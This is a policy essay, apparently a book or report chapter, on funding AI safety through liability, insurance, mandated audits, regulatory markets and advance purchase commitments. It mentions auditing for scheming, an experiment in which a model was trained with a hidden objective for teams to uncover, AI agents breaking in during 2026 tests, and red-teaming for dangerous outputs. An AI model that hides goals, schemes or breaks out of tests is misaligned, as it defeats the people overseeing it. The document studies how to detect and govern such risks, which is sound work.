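Trout doesn't think this is the main problem with large developers. He finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay $20 billion in damages. In 2025 he was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which have grown enormously since. But he chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most insurance any company can buy, and AI could do far more harm than that. In the example above, $20 billion of cover would raise the amount at stake from $50 billion to $70 billion, which is still only 7% of the harm.

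His own case for insurance depends more on competition and overconfidence. Executives racing their competitors may ignore a disaster that would probably happen after they had left, if at all, but they can't ignore a premium due this year. The argument is sensible, but it only works if an insurer is willing to cover the disaster.

### Why insurers avoid catastrophes

An insurer can promise each client far more than that client pays in because few clients have accidents at the same time. Suppose it covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year. If the losses are independent, it should expect about 100 claims a year, or $100 million, and $130 million would cover the claims in more than 99 years out of 100.

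Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and the only danger is a fault in it that would hit them all. Claims still average $100 million a year, but they now come as $10 billion in one year out of 100 and nothing in the other 99. The insurer needs far more capital to earn the same average premium. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but he was worried about thousands of claims at once from a failure in a widely used model.

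Insurers also base prices on past claims, and the newest models have none. A year of safe operation by one model is limited evidence about its successor, which may have new abilities and work with less supervision. Test results could partly replace the missing history, but the broker Gallagher Re found that standard benchmarks fall short of what insurers need, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*.

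Trout finds that insurers have priced new catastrophes fairly well when they knew what to look for. The NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion in insured losses in 2017, yet American cyber insurers paid out only about a third of their premiums that year. By contrast, American insurers typically covered terrorism at no extra charge before 11 September 2001, and the attacks that day left them facing $32.5 billion in losses. Many refused to cover terrorism afterwards, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Insurers know that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they may not have anticipated how one would happen.

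Insurers mostly avoid the worst cases by excluding them from coverage. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. If an AI agent shut down a power grid, the victims might get nothing from the developer's insurer, even if the policy had no AI exclusion.

In any case, the insurance industry couldn't pay for the largest harms. American property and liability insurers have about $1.1 trillion in combined surplus, the capital left after setting aside money for expected claims. That surplus also has to cover hurricanes, house fires and car crashes.

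| Loss or cover | Amount | Share of US insurers' surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's largest policy for AI errors | $0.05 billion | 0.005% |
| Most cover one company can buy, by Trout's estimate | $20 billion | 2% |
| Insured losses on 11 September 2001, in 2001 dollars | $32.5 billion | 3% |
| Direct damage from an AI catastrophe, by AIUC's estimate | $100 billion | 9% |
| The judgment-proof example | $1,000 billion | 91% |
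| A pandemic that kills 10 million people, at $10 million per life | $100,000 billion | about 90 times the surplus |

AIUC's estimate comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report that it wrote with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere. The report argues that insurers could offer AI cover in the billions by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates. That would be a hundred times what today's policies offer, but still far too little for the last two rows.

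### Making companies pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants courts to charge companies for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe bankrupts them. His 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, courts should award punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation for the victim's loss.

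In the judgment-proof example, the company ignores $950 million of the $1 billion in expected harm. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10% chance each year of causing a smaller accident that does $10 million of damage. If a court added $9.5 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the company's expected liability would rise by 10% of that, or $950 million, each year. The company would then have a reason to spend as much on safety as society would want, and its $50 billion in assets would cover the damages.

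The idea is ingenious because it doesn't depend on a company being solvent after a catastrophe or an insurer having a trillion dollars. But the court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was. After the Hugging Face attack, one expert might say that the agents could never have caused a disaster, and another that the world was lucky to avoid one. If the court overestimated the chance of catastrophe tenfold, the damages would be about ten times too high.

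American law is another obstacle, though a legislature could change much of it. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's loss, and in the example they are 950 times the loss. Courts also normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, whereas Weil would apply them to careful companies too. Some states don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so insurers there couldn't pass on the incentive through premiums.

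Weil's proposal would still have two weaknesses after a change in the law. A developer facing $9.5 billion in damages would have a strong reason to hide a near miss, and many of the break-ins during AI tests in 2026 became public only because developers disclosed them. A catastrophe might also come without any smaller accident first. The proposal is therefore best suited to dangers preceded by warnings that outsiders can see.

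### The nuclear model

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and no insurer would take on the whole risk. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 made the reactor's operator responsible for the damage, whoever was at fault, and required it to carry insurance. Insurers pooled their money in a body now called American Nuclear Insurers, and the government agreed to cover larger losses.

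Today each reactor site carries about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of every American reactor share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. That brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Above that, the operators' liability ends and Congress has to decide what to do. Each operator therefore has money at stake in its competitors' safety.

Trout's paper *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) takes this law as a precedent for AI. In his 2025 article he proposes that the few most advanced developers each carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including biological attacks and infrastructure failure. They couldn't use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it wouldn't be independent. Elsewhere he suggests that the government insure what private companies can't, charge premiums based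 on risk and spend them on safety.

Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of that amount a year, but that the market would probably not supply more than $500 million. At the same rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which the largest developers could afford. To address the shortage, Trout proposes that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't, the government would make insurers create a pool like the one for nuclear risks.

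A mutual insurer could become the customer that AI safety companies lack. If five developers each paid it $150 million a year and it spent a tenth of the total on tests and research, that would be $75 million a year, slightly more than METR raised in its record six months. The insurer would also benefit from research that made all its members safer, even if no single member would have paid for that research. But the developers would own the insurer that inspects them, so it would need independent directors and inspectors whom no member could remove.

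Critics question how much of the nuclear model applies to AI. Radiation from a damaged reactor has a known source, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. Trout concedes much of this but replies that even a crude premium, based on how widely a developer's models are used, would discourage the developer from expanding too fast. However, such a premium wouldn't reward the developer for buying a better monitor, so it wouldn't create the demand AI safety companies need.

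*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the nuclear law caps liability at the amount of insurance available to the industry. A cap makes insurance possible, but it also creates the judgment-proof problem by law. Under a $16 billion cap, the company in the earlier example would risk less than a third of what it stands to lose now. A cap for AI would have to be well above what a large developer could pay by itself, or the reform would weaken the developer's incentive to prevent harm.

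### Did nuclear insurers improve safety?

Nuclear insurers have judged risk quite well. American Nuclear Insurers inspects reactor sites and charges more for the worse ones. Its ratings partly match the federal regulator's reports and a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years, but a 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

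The comparison makes the insurers' judgment look a little better than it was. The government report came out in 1975 and the study of premiums two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, so insurers may have learned from an accident that happened too late for the government's experts to consider. Premiums also include profit and a margin for uncertainty, so the risk they imply is higher than the insurers' real estimate.

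Surcharges on dangerous reactors give operators a reason to make them safer, but the evidence Trout cites doesn't separate the surcharges' effect from that of the federal regulator, which can shut a reactor down, or of the industry's own inspections, which became much stricter after Three Mile Island. Insurers have also been cautious with their own money, and after inflation their maximum cover is not substantially higher than in 1957. They seem to have been competent inspectors in an industry where others could already enforce safety. Frontier developers in the United States don't need a licence to train a model, so an AI insurer would have much less help enforcing safety.

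## Can governments create the missing demand?

Governments could create demand for AI defence in two ways where customers don't. An insurer can refuse to cover a dangerous AI model, but a government can order the model's developer to let inspectors in or to stop using it. A government can also spend taxpayers' money on protection that has no other buyer.

### Audits required by law

Illinois has gone further than any other American state by requiring large AI developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, also requires them to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, as California and New York already did. It covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue and takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't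 become compulsory until January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law also protects employees who raise safety concerns (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), which could help auditors find out what a company's documents leave out.

When developers write the rules they are audited against, a company that promises only "appropriate" testing will pass a compliance audit much more easily than one that promises to test every model for a month before release. Compulsory audits could therefore encourage developers to promise less, unless somebody also checks whether the promises are good enough.

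California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. These auditors may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. However, no company has to hire one, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and the office of the law's author, Sen. McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

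SB 813 could still create some demand through the courts. If someone sues a developer over harm done by its AI, an audit that followed an approved standard counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. State approval might also help customers tell good auditors from bad ones. Neither benefit is likely to persuade a developer that doesn't want an auditor.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would go further than Illinois. It would apply to AI models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, and a developer's duties would depend on its size over the previous three years.

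| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| What outsiders check | Whether it follows its own safety framework | The same, and whether its precautions are good enough |
| Who checks | An independent auditor | An auditor, and a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
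| How often | Every year | Ongoing, with a report on the precautions at least every six months |

The verification organisation must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before officials read it. Its work also covers models that the developer uses only internally. If it finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model. This would give AI auditors a regulator with the power to act on their findings, which is part of what made honest audits useful in Gujarat.

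A developer that refused to hire an auditor could owe penalties of up to $1 million a day, so after 20 days the refusal might cost as much as a $20 million audit. But the audits apply only to developers that exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A company that spent billions on research and sold almost nothing would escape them, even though it could be just as dangerous as a company with customers.

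The bill's future is uncertain. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties on developers, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) lists the Illinois law among the bill's targets. In November Trahan published a revised outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to start again. Democrats won both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds it unclear what AI policy will follow. At a panel described in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate both doubted that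 a comprehensive law would pass within a year.

### Europe's duties and the White House accord

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Act doesn't require a yearly outside audit. A code of practice written to help developers comply calls for independent evaluators, except in some cases, such as when a developer can't find a qualified one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

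In the United States the executive branch has preferred promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. The agreement has four parts, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

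- Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, and prevents them from hacking other systems unintentionally.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. A company could probably keep the promise by extending an existing arrangement, as OpenAI and Anthropic could with their embedded evaluators. Companies without one, perhaps including Nvidia or xAI, might become new customers.

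The accord makes it harder for the signatories to argue later that outside audits are impractical. It also says that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense. Until then, a company under pressure to release a model can cut the audit short without breaking any law except, from 2028, Illinois law.

### How much would developers spend on audits?

If laws like these covered ten developers and each paid $20 million a year for its audit, the market would be worth $200 million a year. The number of developers and the fee are illustrative assumptions, and the fee depends on how deep the audit goes.

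| Kind of audit | Assumed fee per developer | Total for ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| A check of documents and procedures | $2 million | $20 million |
| 20 specialists working inside the developer all year | $20 million | $200 million |
| Work on the scale of a global bank's financial audit | $100 million | $1 billion |

The two larger fees are probably affordable, judging by what large companies pay for financial audits. Apple pays its financial auditor roughly $20 million a year, and JPMorganChase pays roughly $100 million for its audit and related work. But financial auditors can rely on decades of agreed accounting rules and thousands of trained staff, while AI auditors have to work out some of their methods as they go along. Early AI audits may therefore be expensive and still find less than financial audits do.

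For the specialists, $200 million would be a lot of money, nearly three times what METR raised in its record six months. But it is less than the $250 million in yearly revenue that one venture-backed company needed in the earlier illustration, and less than a thousandth of the $290 billion yardstick. If four firms shared the market equally, each would take in $50 million. That could support a good professional firm, but probably not the kind of company venture funds look for.

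Audits may create more demand indirectly, because companies spend money to pass them. The United States tightened its financial rules in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and many companies had to have their internal controls audited for the first time. In a survey of 217 companies by Financial Executives International, a professional association, complying cost an average of $4.36 million in the first year. Of that, $1.3 million went to the auditors. The rest, about $2.35 for every dollar of audit fees, paid for staff time, consultants and software. At the same ratio, $200 million of AI audits would lead to about $470 million of other spending, some of it on monitors and tests from AI safety companies. The surveyed companies disliked the new rules, so they may have exaggerated their costs.

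Specialists might not get the audits either. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit, and the big accounting firms did most of the early ones. They had the staff and experience for formal audits, and a platform could easily defend choosing a famous name. Anthropic's choice of an Accenture business as its first embedded evaluator suggests that AI companies may also favour large, established firms. The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed organisation subcontract part of an assessment, so an accounting firm might check the procedures and pay Apollo to test for scheming. Apollo would gain a customer, but the accounting firm would decide how much testing to buy.

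If audits are compulsory, someone must also be paid to check the auditors. The American body that oversees financial auditors had a budget of just under $400 million in 2025, twice the size of the AI audit market in the illustration. It gets most of this from a levy on companies and brokers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would charge developers only for the cost of running a public register, so Congress would have to fund supervision of their auditors.

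### Making companies buy their regulation

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a larger role for private companies in regulating AI. They worry that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules. Private companies have more of both but no authority, so Hadfield and Clark propose combining companies' expertise and speed with governments' authority.

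A government first sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum number of accidents per million miles for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators, which can use different methods to achieve that outcome. One might inspect a company's software, while another might collect data from its cars and order changes when it sees a problem. Every car company must buy regulation from one of these regulators, but can choose which. The government checks the results, and it fines regulators or takes away their licences if the cars they oversee have too many accidents.

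A private regulator that finds a cheaper way to prevent accidents can charge less and win customers, so investors have a reason to fund better methods of regulation. For AI defence, this incentive is the main attraction of a regulatory market, because an ordinary audit law creates demand only for a fixed service. A private regulator could also serve companies in several countries if each government licensed it, so a developer would not have to satisfy different inspectors in each country.

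Private regulators might compete by being lenient, as did New York's emissions-testing stations, which seldom suffered when a car they had passed went on polluting. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators could safely compete on price and method as long as the government enforced the outcome. A lenient regulator would attract customers at first, but would lose its licence and all its customers when the results came in. This is a good answer for self-driving cars, because accidents are frequent enough to count.

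Large AI companies might also capture the private regulators, which would then serve the companies they are supposed to control. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this risk and point out that it exists in ordinary regulation too. They rely on the government to watch the private regulators, which should be easier than watching every AI company. But this assumes that the government would be willing to withdraw a licence. If only three private regulators could oversee frontier AI and one of them had half the developers as customers, withdrawing its licence would leave those developers without supervision, so officials might prefer to give it another chance.

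The difficulty is greatest when nobody can measure the outcome. Suppose the government wanted each developer to keep the risk of causing a catastrophe below 1% a year. If the risk were exactly 1%, the probability of seeing no catastrophe in $n$ years of operation would be $0.99^n$. To be 95% confident that the true risk is lower, the government would need

$$0.99^n<0.05,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\geq 299 .$$

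With ten developers, that would take about 30 years without a catastrophe, even if the technology didn't change. A bad regulator could keep its licence for decades, and the first clear evidence against it might be a catastrophe.

Hadfield and Clark want governments to get much better at measuring AI systems, which would allow them to use warning signs instead. For example, a private regulator might have to ensure that an expert red team gets dangerous biological instructions out of a model in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts. By the reasoning above, showing this takes about 30,000 attempts without a success, which is feasible if software does most of the attacking. But this would be a good target only if a low success rate in tests meant a low risk from real terrorists, who may try something the red team didn't think of.

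*Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, models how a government's way of paying private regulators affects safety. In the model, if regulators earn a reward only when they catch a company behaving unsafely, companies learn to behave just well enough for the current level of inspection, and the regulators then earn too little to invest in better methods. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators regularly and withdrawing the payment when they miss something they should have caught. The result comes from a simplified game, not real regulators, but it is evidence against the popular idea of paying inspectors a bounty for each violation.

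The FRONTIER Act's licensed verification organisations come close to a regulatory market. Each would propose its own tests and measures in its licence application, and the very large developers would have to hire one. An organisation would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This resembles the rule that Bova and colleagues recommend. The bill would also protect these organisations from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. That would help small ones that could never insure against such claims, but it would leave the threat of losing their licence as the main incentive to verify models carefully.

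The outcome in the bill is very hard to measure. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the risk of catastrophe. Two honest experts could disagree a hundredfold about that risk, and they could also disagree about the benefits. Each verification organisation would therefore have to apply its own standard, and developers would have a reason to choose the organisation whose standard suited them best. Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies in Washington, told the December panel that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure, Keith reports. The companies he represents would probably welcome the delay, but he is right that the definition should come first.

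### What governments buy now

Governments can also pay for AI defence directly. They do so already, though their spending is small.

| Buyer | What it pays for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | AI Security Institute | £66 million a year |
| US Congress | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| European Commission | Outside help with testing for severe AI risks, tender of 2025 | About €9 million |
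| Two US research agencies | Prizes for AI that finds and repairs software flaws, 2023 to 2025 | $29.5 million |
| US Department of Defense | AI from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, contracts of 2025 | Up to $800 million |

The last row covers AI for the Pentagon's own use rather than AI defence. The Pentagon offered four developers up to $200 million each for advanced AI. The combined maximum of $800 million is about 80 times the most that Congress allowed the American testing centre for the year. The contracts could run for more than one year, so the annual ratio may be smaller, but the government clearly gave using AI a higher priority than testing it.

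A government institute is useful because it can work on the most dangerous problems whether or not anyone would pay for the results. But it needs staff, and at the earlier assumption of $1 million per specialist, $10 million pays for ten. Newsday (2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their release, if the developers agree. Ten specialists could not examine several models at once in much depth. Either the centre gets more money, or it has to buy the work from outside firms, which would give AI safety companies a customer that doesn't build AI.

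A government can also create a market without spending much more, by setting conditions for what it already buys. American agencies normally use only cloud-computing services that have passed a security review under a programme called FedRAMP. An accredited private assessor does much of the checking, and the cloud company usually pays. Several firms now earn part of their income from this work, including Schellman, which also audits companies for AIUC's certificate. A similar condition for AI would apply to any developer that wanted government customers, without a new law for the whole industry.

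However, a government customer doesn't always want a safer product, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. A ministry that wants a capable system quickly has much the same reasons to be impatient with testing as a private customer does. Governments that want to promote safety through what they buy would need an office outside the buying department to set the conditions of purchase.

### A promise to buy vaccines

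An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product at a set price if someone develops it. It is meant for products that many people need but can't pay for, and the buyer pays nothing if nobody succeeds. The best-known one was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries.

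In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidise vaccines for poor countries. A manufacturer that joined had to offer its vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, far below the price in rich countries. In return, it received an extra $3.50 on its early doses, so it earned $7 on each. The higher price helped pay for new factories, and the price limit meant that poor countries could still get the vaccine when the extra money ran out.

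The aim was to supply 200 million doses a year, and each manufacturer's share of the $1.5 billion matched its share of that target. A company that promised 20 million doses a year could earn a tenth of the money, or $150 million. At $3.50 a dose, this subsidised about 43 million of the 200 million doses it would supply over the ten years. The World Bank guaranteed the donors' payments, so a company that built a factory didn't have to worry that a new government would refuse to pay.

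The vaccines spread quickly. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder find in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that pneumococcal vaccination in poor countries caught up with the world average about five years sooner than rotavirus vaccination, which had no such commitment. They also cite an estimate that the pneumococcal vaccines had saved 700,000 lives. The $1.5 billion comes to about $2,100 per life saved, though donors also paid most of the basic price of the vaccines. All three economists had helped to design the scheme, so they weren't neutral.

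Critics think the donors overpaid. Most of the money went to Pfizer and GSK, which had already developed their vaccines for rich countries when the scheme began. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, argued that the companies didn't need such a large subsidy and that the price remained too high. The Serum Institute of India's cheaper vaccine, at about $2 a dose, arrived only around the end of 2019, when most of the subsidy had gone to the two larger companies. The commitment also can't be credited with all of the 700,000 lives saved by the vaccines, because some countries would have bought the vaccines anyway.

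Both sides make good points, and they disagree mostly about what the scheme was for. It seems to have persuaded companies to build factories for an existing type of product and sell it cheaply, but it is poor evidence that a promise to buy can lead to an invention. For AI defence, this suggests using such promises to get hospitals and water suppliers the tools that already work in rich companies, and being more cautious about using them to pay for scientific breakthroughs.

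A government could, for example, promise $200 million for software that protects small water companies. It would pay the supplier $10,000 for each of the first 20,000 companies protected, and the supplier would have to keep selling the software for at most $1,000 a year for ten years afterwards. Investors could then finance a start-up whose eventual customers have almost no money. Unlike OpenAI's $1 billion in credits, the money could go to any supplier that met the standard. The promise would have to include help with installing repairs.

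### What could a buyer ask for?

A promise to buy works only if the contract defines success. A vaccine buyer can ask for a trial that measures how many children the vaccine protects. Comparable tests are possible for only some AI defence products.

| Protection | What a contract could require | Is there a good test? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software flaws | Repairing a set share of hidden, planted flaws without breaking the program | Yes |
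| Cleaning indoor air | Removing a set share of airborne particles from a room in use | Yes |
| Screening DNA orders | Catching a set share of dangerous sequences in a secret test | Mostly, if experts keep updating it |
| Guardrails | Withstanding a paid red team for a set number of hours | Partly |
| Detecting schemers | Finding hidden aims that researchers have trained into a model | Only for planted aims |
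| Controlling AI much more capable than people | Nobody knows yet | No |

The American prizes for repairing software show how well a clear test can work. The research agency DARPA planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and teams built AI systems to find and repair them without human help. In the final round in 2025, the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The finalists agreed to release their systems to the public for free.

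Even a good test can go out of date. In 2025 Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign known toxins and found that many of the new versions got past the software that DNA manufacturers used to screen orders. The software's suppliers improved it. But a government that had promised in 2023 to buy any product that caught the known toxins might have had to pay for one that missed the redesigned versions. The vaccine scheme had an independent committee to decide whether a product qualified. An AI scheme would need one too, with the power to make the test harder. Companies would worry that the committee might change the test just as they were about to pass it, so the contract would have to limit how often the committee could change it.

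Tools that look for hidden aims are harder to test. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, failed. A government could pay for tools that pass tests of this kind. But a company would build its tool to find aims that people had planted, and these may leave different traces from aims that a model develops by itself. The government might then own a tool that finds planted aims well but misses the others, and officials who trusted it could be less careful than if they had bought nothing.

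Grants and salaries suit this kind of work better than a promise to buy, because they pay people to investigate before anyone can define success. Governments can also pay for the test. Research groups that disagree about scheming could each build models with hidden aims, using different methods, and keep the details secret from the companies that make detectors. A detector that worked on all of these models might still miss a real schemer, but a government would have a much better reason to buy it.
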